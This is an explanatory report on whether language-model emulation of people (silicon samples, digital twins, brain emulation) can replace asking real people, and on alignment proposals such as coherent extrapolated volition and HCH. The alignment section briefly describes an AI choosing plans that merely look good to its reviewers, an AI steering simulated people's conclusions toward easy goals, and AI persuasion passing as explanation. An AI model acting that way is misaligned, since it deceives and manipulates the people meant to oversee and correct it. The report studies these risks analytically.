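# Whether AI emulation can replace human preferences and perspectives

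## What it means to replace a person's judgement with a model of it

Governments, companies and researchers usually find out what people think by asking them. In the past few years, more of them have instead described a person to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and taken the model's output as that person's answer. This is a form of emulation, which means using a model to produce the judgement that a person or group would give, without asking them. The alternative, live judgement, is an answer that a real person gives after considering the question at the time.

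A city council that is thinking of closing a shopping street to cars can ask its residents what they think. Camden, a London borough, planned something like this for adult social care. According to Camden Citizen's *AI-driven public conversation on social care set for autumn launch, council says*, the council and the think tank Demos agreed on a €1m trial in which AI tools would help more residents take part, but the views would still come from the residents. A council could instead query models of its residents. *Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning* describes a case in Turku, Finland, where synthetic residents and synthetic experts tried out a digital planning tool.

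This report examines the claim that querying models gives biased or incomplete information compared with letting independent people think for themselves. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), from the nonpartisan American polling organisation Pew Research Center, defends that claim for opinion surveys, drawing on an experiment that compared simulated respondents with real ones. Opponents argue that a model with enough data about people will give much the same answers, faster and for less money. Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) quotes a Harvard political science panel that in 2024 expected computers to take over filling out surveys and humans to fill in the gaps. Even James Bisbee, a Vanderbilt political scientist and critic of simulated respondents, told the magazine that polling real people gets harder and more expensive every year.

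eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that in many policy decisions legitimacy comes from giving a voice to the people affected. This objection would hold even if a model got every answer right, because it concerns what the council owes its residents. It is often confused with the claim here, which is about what the council learns.

### Four levels of emulation

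Models of people differ in how much they contain about any one person. Population statistics contain the least, and ordinary polls already depend on them. The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling* gives the example of a pollster who reaches 80 per cent Republicans and 20 per cent Democrats in a country that is probably split evenly, and who rebalances the results to match. If 30 per cent of those Republicans and 80 per cent of those Democrats favour a measure, the raw figure is 40 per cent support and the rebalanced figure is 55 per cent. The published number is therefore the output of a model, and it depends on which model the pollster chooses. When Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data in 2016, their results spanned a range of 5 points. But weighting only changes how much each answer counts, and every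 answer still comes from a person.

The next two levels use language models. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, whoever the supposed writer is. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust it to make the kinds of answers those people preferred more likely. They often use a reward model, a second model trained on those comparisons to score answers in place of a human rater. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of data such as survey responses.

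This process limits emulation in two ways. The training text stops at a cutoff date, so later events are absent unless somebody writes them into the prompt, and the answers that raters like may not be the ones the public would give. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that predicting all sorts of humans is different work from being one. For example, a model can learn to predict what a drunk man writes without anything like drunkenness going on inside it. That seems right about the mechanism, but it doesn't settle how good the predictions are.

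A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a person with a given description. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee had ChatGPT adopt personas with particular demographic and political characteristics and then report their feelings about various social and political groups. A set of such answers used in place of a survey is called a simulated sample, or silicon sample. Companies already sell these samples. In *It’s kind of like magic*, Key (2026) reported that Prime Radiant, an opinion research company, was building a tool for a British mayoral election that would use synthetic respondents to suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street.

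A personal digital twin is a model of one named individual, built by giving a language model that person's interviews, writing or past survey answers. One public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds more than 500 responses from each of 2,058 people, according to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). The term "digital twin" is older than language models. *Who are you?* (2026) traces it to physical design and manufacturing, and cities use it for replicas of their traffic and energy use.

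In its experiment, Pew Research Center made a language-model twin of each panel member who had answered a given survey. Each twin's prompt contained the member's demographic details, voting history and religious attendance, plus 71 items from an earlier political survey. It also included a short "expert reflection" on what this profile might imply about the person, written by a second language model in the role of a social scientist. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time, and each answer went into the prompt so that later answers could be consistent with earlier ones.

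Population statistics, persona prompts and digital twins, which all exist now, predict a person's judgements from records. Human whole-brain simulation, which exists only in theory, would reproduce the process that generates those judgements, neuron by neuron. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the problem into recording neural activity, mapping the wiring between neurons, and building a working computational model. So far, the field has only reached insects. In March 2026 a company, Eon Systems, claimed to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, but The Decoder pointed out in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the company had not released the new part of the work. A mouse, by comparison, has about 70 million neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains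 on a Computer* predicts the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

### Preferences and perspectives

A model of a resident's judgement could be meant to reproduce her preference or her perspective. If the council offers three options (close the street, close it at weekends, or leave it alone), her preference is her ranking of the three. Her perspective also includes what she notices about the street, which reasons count for her, and which options she would add. A pharmacist on the street might rank "leave it alone" first because her medicines arrive by van at 8 am, but say she would happily support closing it from 9 am. The council didn't list that option, so no ranking of the three could include it.

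People who run consultations tend to stress that judgement involves more than a stated preference. Marco Pistore, whose Italian research institute is involved in a planned digital replica of Bologna, worries in GovInsider's *Civic digital twin?* about how to fit a city to residents whose backgrounds and expectations give them different impressions of it. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, write from experience of public opinion research in Singapore that someone may sound supportive of a policy at first but raise quite different concerns when asked to reflect.

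A multiple-choice poll of real people also throws away the pharmacist's reason, so it would be unfair to fault only models for losing it. A fair comparison puts the same question, in the same format, to the person and the model. Most of the available evidence comes from multiple-choice surveys, so it bears on preferences. Even if a model matched every such survey perfectly, the surveys would not have tested how well it captures perspectives.

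### Three possible losses

Emulation can get the average wrong, so that the council believes residents favour closure when they oppose it. It can get the average right but show too little variation, leaving out the strong opponents and strong supporters. It can also miss a new consideration or option that a real person would have raised. Fintan Smith, a pollster whom Key interviewed, thought simulated samples might be adequate for a fairly standard market research tracker but might fail on anything "novel", such as a general election in which the party leaders start dressing up as chickens.

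These losses can occur separately, as an invented example shows. Five residents each rate the closure from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), and four models predict their ratings.

| | Pharmacist | Courier | Student | Teacher | Café owner | Average | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | | | |
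| Flat model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined | 0.80 |
| Shifted model | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Swapped model | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Matching model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The flat model gets the average exactly right without any information about individuals. The shifted model puts all five people in the correct order but would lead the council to close a street that its residents want open. The swapped model gets both the average and the spread right but gives the wrong answer for everyone except the student, and pollsters could not detect those errors from the totals. *Who are you?* describes the general failure as matching a population but not the individual people in it. This failure is harmless if the council only wants to know the overall level of support, but serious if it wants to know whom to compensate.

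The table can't show any fault in the matching model. But if the pharmacist would also have proposed closing the street from nine o'clock, and the model suggests nothing similar, the council has lost the most useful suggestion anyone had. Detecting that loss takes a study that collects ideas as well as ratings.

### How researchers measure the gap

The usual measure of accuracy for whole populations is average absolute error in percentage points. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, illustrate it with a question about smoking that has four answers. An invented survey puts the answers at 15, 8, 19 and 55 per cent, and the true figures are 9, 3, 22 and 63. The survey is off by 6, 5, 3 and 8 points, so its average error is 5.5 points. When Mercer and Lau compared real surveys with official statistics, they found an average error of 2.6 points for online panels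 that recruit their members at random and 5.8 points for panels that people join by themselves.

This measure is sensitive to how finely one divides the answers. When Pew Research Center asked about abortion, 60 per cent of American adults said it should be legal in all or most cases, as did 62 per cent of the simulated respondents. The average error is 2 points if the answers are grouped into legal and illegal, but 10.5 points if all four original answers are kept. This is because the simulated sample had too many people in the two middle categories, too few who wanted abortion legal in all cases (13 per cent, against 23 per cent in the real survey), and nobody who wanted it illegal in all cases (against 11 per cent).

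For individuals, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called individual accuracy, which is 1 minus the mean absolute deviation (the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's) divided by the range of the scale. If the human answers 5 and the twin answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. That is less impressive than it sounds, because answers drawn at random scored 0.629 across the questions in the study. If real answers spread evenly over a scale, a model that always picks the midpoint scores 0.75. The flat model in the table gets 0.80 for the same reason.

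Correlation across people corrects for this. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. For the swapped model, the residents' answers differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model's differ from its average by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives −10. Dividing that by 10, the sum of squares for each set, gives −1. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation and accuracy can differ. Two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. Accuracy is the same whether their twins both answer 3 or answer 3 and 5, because the average miss is one point in both cases. The twins show which person gave the higher answer only in the second case.

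Some studies instead calculate a separate correlation across questions for each person. This tends to make models look better, because a model can do well just by reflecting that nearly everyone rates certain things above others.

The ratio of standard deviations is the spread of the simulated answers divided by the spread of the real ones. If a model predicted 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 for the five residents, the ratio would be 0.5, even though the average and the correlation would both be perfect. A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion, meaning that answers vary less across simulated people than across real ones.

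People do not always give the same answer when asked a question twice, so a twin should not be expected to predict their answers perfectly. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions twice and compare the twins' accuracy with this test-retest consistency. In the first test of Twin-2K-500, as Peng and colleagues report it, twins reached an accuracy of 72 per cent, which was 88 per cent of what people achieved when answering again and implies that people's own consistency was about 82 per cent.

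A well-known study that built twins from two-hour interviews reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent, which is the twins' score divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Pereira and Xing report this as "85 per cent accuracy", omitting the adjustment. If people had repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time, the twins' unadjusted score would have been 68 per cent. The measure also treats every changed answer as noise, although some people may have thought about the question before answering it again.

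## Alignment proposals that consult a simulated human

A digital twin succeeds if it gives the same answer as the person it copies. In 2004, long before anyone built twins from language models, researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want) were discussing a more ambitious kind of emulation. They wanted an AI to predict what people would say if they knew more and had far longer to think. They were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, and doubted that people could direct such a system just by answering its questions.

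One problem with having people review an AI's decisions is that people are slow. Suppose an AI makes one important decision every second, or 86,400 a day. A person who spends five minutes on each can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so keeping up would take 900 reviewers, and none of them would have time for a decision that takes an hour to understand. The AI might also fool them. If it picks the plans they approve of most, it will tend to find plans that look good to them, whether or not the plans are good.

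People sometimes ask for things they don't want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

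If programmers wrote down an AI's values themselves, they would probably get them wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from a reference site on alignment, imagines ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. People today may be making mistakes that are just as bad. Several proposals would therefore have the AI work out what to value by modelling people and their values, an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity.

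### Coherent extrapolated volition

In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI first models each living person's mind in as much detail as its predictions require. It then uses these models to predict what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. In principle, it approximates the result of adding new knowledge to a person's mind, letting her think for a year, and checking her opinions again after fifty years.

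Knowing more is enough to make Fred choose box B. His wish to be a better person matters in a different case, in which he wants to kill a man called Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI's model of Fred shows that his real motive is hatred, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

The AI also estimates how much to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". A man is muddled if he would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if he didn't get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept "box B" at once, so the distance is short. At long distance, a person would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

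Finally, the AI looks for wishes that cohere across people. It weighs the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60 per cent. Warnings need less agreement than positive instructions. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody can grasp today, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes. Where the predictions diverge, it leaves the options open and waits for people to decide. Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind and came to see the rules for weighing agreement as optional, because the extrapolation was mainly meant to find out what system people would want in its place. He left both versions in the document.

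A sufficiently exact simulation of a person might itself be a person, so Yudkowsky discussed limiting the AI to models that are not sentient. He accepted that this might make its predictions about individuals less accurate, but hoped it could still predict whole populations. For instance, it might predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition, without necessarily predicting any particular person's answer correctly. He thought this might be enough for emergencies.

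The proposal still gives actual people some say. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acts, and Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their volitions. Until then, the AI could overrule what people say they want. Yudkowsky thought that humans shouldn't treat their friends this way, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's decision. Letting a machine overrule people only makes sense if it extrapolates far better than they can. Arbital's later account therefore recommends building an AI for limited tasks first and saving this proposal for the second AI.

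### One brain and centuries of reflection

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to turn the general idea into a precise definition of an AI's goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, with higher numbers for better worlds. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

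*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes Christiano's method, in which programmers write down a mathematical model of a single human brain and specify an environment for it to think in. Within this definition, the modelled person spends centuries reflecting on what is good, and U is whatever utility function she comes up with. U has a definite value even if nobody runs the simulation, just as there is a definite number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, although counting them is infeasible.

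The AI then picks the action with the highest expected utility, given what it can infer about the person's conclusions. Suppose it is deciding whether to close the shopping street from the earlier example, and leaving the street open has a utility of 0. The AI assigns a 70 per cent probability to the reflecting person rating closure at 10 and a 30 per cent probability to her rating it at −40. The expected utility of closure is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5. So the AI leaves the street open, even though it estimates that she would probably favour closing it.

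Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. But he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Many copies working for a day each

HCH, a deliberately circular abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH", replaces the centuries of reflection with a tree of short jobs. A simulated person receives a question and has, say, a day to answer it. She can send parts of the question to copies of herself, who can do the same with their parts. If the pharmacist is asked about the street, she might ask one copy about deliveries and another about wheelchair access, then write her answer from their replies. If everyone above the bottom level consults ten copies, a tree with four levels below the pharmacist contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000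 + 10,000 = 11,111 simulated people. Together they do about 30 years of work, with each person working for at most a day.

Short jobs have the advantage that researchers can check them by giving the real pharmacist the same one-day task and comparing her answer with the simulated one. Researchers cannot run this test for centuries of thought.

The copies of the pharmacist in HCH exchange only what they can write down. When a person takes in an argument, her mind changes in ways she can't fully put into words, and in HCH those changes are lost at the end of each copy's day. Thirty years of one-day jobs could therefore easily lead to different conclusions than one person thinking for thirty years. The copies also start with the same blind spots. If the pharmacist never thinks about taxi drivers, the other 11,110 copies may not either, so the tree lacks the range of perspectives found in a meeting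 of 11,111 residents.

### Predictions that nobody can check

An AI that can't exactly simulate centuries of a person's thought has to approximate it, and there is no agreed standard for a good approximation. An approximation is presumably close to the person's eventual values if it gets the important things right, but the AI was supposed to learn what is important from the simulation.

Defenders of indirect normativity reply that the AI needs no standard of closeness, because it can treat the person's conclusion as an unknown quantity and maximise expected utility, as in the street example. This gives the AI a way to decide, but the decision depends on its probabilities. Closing the street becomes the better choice once the chance of a favourable judgement exceeds 80 per cent, because 0.8 × 10 equals 0.2 × 40. If one AI estimates the chance at 70 per cent and another at 85, they will do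 opposite things, and nobody can find out which was better calibrated because the reflection never takes place. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that an AI that pursues a slightly wrong utility function hard enough may produce a world very different from the one the right function would have favoured.

Predicting a group's deliberation is harder still, because the AI probably couldn't just follow rules the group agreed on at the start. A group with plenty of time would probably try many sets of rules, and it would want to be able to abandon any it adopted. The AI would have to predict the outcome of this process, which might never reach one.

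Perhaps that demands too much certainty. People trust their own future reasoning even though they will use textbooks they haven't checked line by line, and they don't worry that a toaster will corrupt their values. On this view, it is enough to show that a process makes people's thinking smarter without introducing a harmful aim of its own. But people have long experience with textbooks, and no superintelligence is searching those textbooks for subtle errors to exploit. One might search an AI's imitation of human reasoning for such errors.

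### What the environment does to the person

Before the simulated person starts thinking, the programmers have to decide what her life is like. This is a moral decision, though it looks like a technical one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, also seems to be part of why people care about each other.

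Centuries in an artificial environment could also change people for the worse in ways that nobody predicted. A simulated group might develop harmful social pressures, or be drawn to a possible future that looks extremely attractive but would be awful. One reply is that the simulated people should be able to foresee any flaw that we can, and could watch for it themselves, for example by quarantining part of their community and studying it from outside.

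That reply works only if the simulated people notice in time. People who have already altered themselves may not see anything wrong, and someone outside the simulation might have spotted a danger that nobody inside thought of. Adding people with different outlooks would help, but would also create more opportunities for social pressure. It therefore seems sensible to leave technical puzzles to the simulated people but settle as much as possible about their environment beforehand. Live people would then have to do some of the moral thinking that the simulation was supposed to do for them.

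Simulation doesn't guarantee protection from manipulation either. The simulated people might try to predict how the AI outside the simulation will react to their conclusions. The AI could then influence those conclusions through its behaviour, and it would have a reason to steer them towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The designers could tell the simulated people to ignore the AI, but people who are free to reflect may decide to stop ignoring it.

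### Many ways to reflect

Even with a perfect simulation and a harmless environment, there may be no single answer for the AI to find. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad arguments, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. An idealized version of her that had read everything, including the novel, would see the conversion as an insight, but she sees it as brainwashing. The order of reading may also matter, so two versions of her with the same information could still want different things.

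What people want also depends on their society. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know the outcome of a mathematical game played on a grid. It is hard to say which of the computer scientist's interests the hunter-gatherer already had in some undeveloped form.

Extreme idealization makes the problem worse. A version of the altruist with full information about the universe might need a brain the size of a galaxy. If it told her to replace a world of happy puppies with some pattern of light that it could not explain to her, she would have no obvious way to tell whether it had discovered something wonderful or had stopped being anything like her.

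One decent reply is that different kinds of reflection might converge, or that most of them might at least agree on a good deal. Another is Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI act only on what coheres. In Arbital's example, the AI stops a rival system from turning everybody into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but it doesn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

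The second reply seems right, but it concedes a lot. Hardly anyone needs a simulation to learn that people don't want to become paperclips. Where people disagree now, and might still disagree after centuries of thought, the AI has to leave the question open. If people partly create their values by making choices, there is no fact for the AI to predict until they choose.

### Whose reflection counts

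Another problem with Christiano's version is that it relies on one person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls this person a "philosopher-sovereign" and points out that the choice of brain would be extremely controversial. She might move far from her current opinions over centuries of thought, but she would start from her own temperament and experiences, and nobody else could interrupt her.

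The natural remedy is to model everyone, as Yudkowsky proposed. The programmers then have to decide how much weight to give each model. Arbital's page argues for weighting everyone now alive equally, partly because this is an obvious point on which people could agree. A commenter on that page doubted that it was obvious. Someone might prefer to include animals or all humans who have ever lived, or to weight people by their current influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

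Even with equal weights and perfectly accurate models of everyone, bargaining between the models can go badly wrong. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one scheme, in which everybody has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, that the other 99 per cent would each create heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, failed bargaining is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating hell, and the rest would do better to accept.

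### Keeping real people in charge

An AI could help people stay safe and in control while they reflect for themselves, and ask them when a decision comes up. It might then not need to know where centuries of reflection would lead. This approach requires the AI to be competent and to remain under human control, but its designers don't have to define ideal reasoning first. For the shopping street, the AI might suggest a month's trial with removable barriers, and advise against digging up the road until the residents had finished debating the change.

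This approach avoids some of the problems of path dependence. People's values will still depend on which books they read and whom they talk to, but one history will actually happen, and the people living through it can object along the way. Yudkowsky had some sympathy with this view, writing that people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated volitions for them, because they might eventually know no method except asking.

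The most obvious drawback of keeping people in charge is delay. If people take decades to make up their minds, less patient people with less cautious AI may act first. Some decisions also can't wait, so the AI has to guess which options people will want to have kept. The AI therefore still has to emulate people, but it mostly makes short-range predictions, which people can correct when they turn out to be wrong.

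Manipulation is the other serious problem. An AI that explains the options to people also influences which facts they see and in what order, and it may be hard to tell explanation from persuasion. Other people's AI systems will also be trying to persuade them. Some people may not want to reflect at all. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* raises the worry that status games could make people want to freeze their moral views. Critics also question whether an AI that can't work out what a person would value on reflection is competent in the relevant sense. Such an AI might not recognise when someone else was misleading that person.

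Isolating simulated people from the world would protect them from outside propaganda, but it would also make them completely dependent on whoever designed their environment. Real people can compare sources and change advisers. For decisions that can wait, they look like the safer choice, provided that they keep the power to reverse what the AI has done.

### Options that people cannot understand

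Asking a person is useful only if she can understand the question. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would probably have options that no human could have imagined, and that human concepts would fit these options badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he writes fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In one memoir, the humans may give the ants information but may not intervene. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. This is a problem for live consultation, because people can't approve a treatment for a problem they can't conceive of, however honest and patient the AI is.

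Another memoir describes the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to infer what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, with some controversy even within the Council, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the question means anything, because ants that could understand it would have to be different from real ants.

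Conitzer explicitly sets aside the emulation of human brains, but his argument is a problem for it too. A faithful copy of a person shares her conceptual limits, and running it faster may not remove them. An enhanced copy might understand the new options, but, as with the galaxy-sized brain, she can't tell whether it still speaks for her. The argument is weaker if the gap in understanding is smaller than the one between humans and ants, since people might then learn enough, with help, to make useful decisions. Conitzer thinks nobody can be confident of that, and notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

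The problem counts against both live consultation and emulation, but they fail in different ways. A live person who can't follow a proposal can say so and refuse it, though she may miss out on an enormous benefit. A simulation can give a definite answer to a question that has none, without anyone noticing. This favours live consultation for strange, optional projects such as the ant spaceships. The case for emulation is stronger in an emergency, when people's wishes are usually much easier to guess. The Council could have saved the colonies from the fungus without any theory of counterfactual preferences, because the ants presumably wanted to survive.

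## What theory says a model of a person can and cannot contain

Residents can understand most of the questions a council asks, and those questions have answers. But according to information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, the data available to any model limits how well it can predict those answers, and more computing power can't remove that limit.

### The information bound

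Let Y be the pharmacist's next judgement, such as a yes or no to closing the street. Let D be all the data the model draws on, including its training text, its prompt and any records about her. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y without the data, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(Y|D) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has the data and makes the best possible use of them. The difference is the information that D carries about Y:

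I(Y; D) = H(Y) − H(Y|D).

The data processing inequality concerns an output Ŷ that a model computes from D alone. This output can't carry more information about Y than D does:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; D).

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model step by step. The prompt leaves out part of the situation, the model's internal representation may lose part of the prompt, and the output may lose part of the representation. No step can add information, so at least H(Y|D) bits about the pharmacist's judgement, called the residual information, stay unknown.

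Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, applies the bound to a forecaster who gives a probability for each outcome and receives a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The lowest possible average penalty is H(Y|D). Real forecasters do worse because their probabilities differ from the true ones. A better model can bring the average penalty closer to H(Y|D), but lowering H(Y|D) itself requires better data.

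For example, suppose residents split evenly on closing the street, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and a model is right 75 per cent of the time whether it predicts yes or no. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the prediction is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits, so the model captures about 0.19 bits. At 60 per cent accuracy it would capture only 0.03 bits, and at 90 per cent, 0.53. If 80 per cent of residents favoured closure, a model could be right 80 per cent of the time by predicting yes for everyone, but it would capture nothing about who disagrees.

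The bound doesn't determine how large H(Y|D) is, so it is less damaging to emulation than it may sound. The 75 per cent model shows that its data contain at least 0.19 bits about the answer, but a better model might find more in the same data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes between computing longer, which can reveal what the data already imply, and making new observations, which changes the data. If one record gives the pharmacist's delivery time and another gives the proposed closing hours, a model could predict her objection by comparing them, even if nobody had written the objection down. Someone who favours emulation can therefore accept the inequality and still claim that existing data about people contain enough information, which only experiments can settle.

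The inequality also assumes that the model's output doesn't affect the judgement. If the council prints the predicted answer on a form as the default, some residents will leave it there. The model will then look more accurate without containing any more information about them.

### Signal and noise

Some residual information only reflects the mistakes people make when they misread a question, click the wrong box or answer in a hurry, and a council gains nothing by predicting these.

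Suppose that people who answer a yes/no question twice give the same answer 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each person has a stable view and reports the opposite with probability e, independently each time. The two answers match if both are correct reports or both are mistakes:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8.

This gives a flip rate e of about 11 per cent. A model that always predicted the stable view would therefore match a person's answer about 89 per cent of the time. She matches her own earlier answer only 80 per cent of the time, because that comparison involves two noisy answers instead of one. On the interview study's relative measure, this model would score 0.887 ÷ 0.8, or 111 per cent.

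Test-retest agreement is therefore not a strict ceiling on accuracy. But the same 80 per cent agreement could also arise if 60 per cent of people never waver and the other 40 per cent choose between the two answers at random each time. Half of that second group would repeat their answer by chance, bringing total agreement to 80 per cent, and no model could be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If a person's two answers are independent and her underlying view stays the same, the best possible accuracy lies between these two cases, from 80 to 89 per cent.

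These conditions can fail. Someone who answered at random may remember her answer and repeat it, so the retest makes her look more predictable than she was. Someone else may change her answer for a good reason. If the pharmacist's deliveries move to 6 am and she starts to support closing the street, a model given the new timetable could predict the change.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gives some idea of how much stable opinion a typical description of a person leaves out. Suchecki and Florès used data on 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, which covers 28 countries, and took 31 attributes of each person, including age, health, income and personal values. A regression fitted to the human data predicted people's answers to 15 attitude questions from these attributes, and explained 19 per cent of the variance in those answers.

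The remaining 81 per cent includes noise. Suchecki and Florès had no repeated human answers, so they assumed different values for reliability, the share of variance that reflects stable differences between people. With a reliability of 0.7, noise makes up 30 per cent of the variance, which leaves 51 per cent for stable differences that the regression missed. Even with a reliability of 0.5, the missed differences make up 31 per cent, well above the 19 per cent that the attributes explained. A more flexible method might explain somewhat more with the same attributes, though Suchecki and Florès found that allowing the attributes to interact made little difference. Describing a person by 31 attributes seems to leave out a lot of real opinion.

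### Why the best predictions vary too little

Even a perfect predictor will give answers that are too similar if its data are limited. Suppose the council scores predictions by their squared error. The best prediction for each resident is then the average answer of everyone with the same data, which statisticians write as f = E[Y|D]. Each real answer is this average plus a personal difference:

Y = f + e.

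The personal differences average zero among people with the same data, so they are uncorrelated with f. The variances therefore add up:

Var(Y) = Var(f) + Var(e).

For the same reason, the covariance between Y and f is just Var(f). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

r = Var(f) / √(Var(Y) × Var(f)) = √(Var(f) / Var(Y)).

Squaring both sides gives Var(f) = r² × Var(Y). The ratio of standard deviations is therefore r itself.

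The five residents from the earlier example rated the closure 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model's only data are that the pharmacist and the courier depend on vans and the other three don't. Its best predictions are 1.5 for each van user and 4 for each of the others. The real ratings have a variance of 2, and the predictions have a variance of 1.5. The correlation between the two is 0.87, and its square is 0.75, which equals 1.5 divided by 2.

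The data in this example are unusually informative. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 between digital twins and the people they copied. At that correlation, the variance of the best predictions is only 4 per cent of the variance of people's answers. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.3, and nearly everybody would get a prediction close to the average. A formula that Catt gives for bell-shaped quantities converts a correlation of 0.2 into about 0.03 bits per question, which is about what a model captures on an evenly split yes/no question if it is right 60 per cent of the time.

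### Restoring the spread

A developer who wants simulated residents to vary as much as real ones can stretch the predictions, moving each one further from the average. She can also draw at random, giving each simulated resident the answer of a randomly chosen person with the same data. The table compares the methods when the best predictions correlate at 0.2 with the real answers.

| Method | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation with the real person | Average squared error, as a share of human variance |
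|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the average | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Best point prediction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Best prediction, stretched fivefold | 1 | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| Random draw from people with the same data | 1 | 0.04 | 1.92 |

Random drawing restores the spread but makes individual predictions much worse. The correlation falls from r to r² because the random part of each draw is unrelated to the person it stands for. In the van example, random draws might swap the pharmacist's 1 and the courier's 2. In the yes/no example, always choosing the likelier answer is right 75 per cent of the time, while drawing yes or no with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

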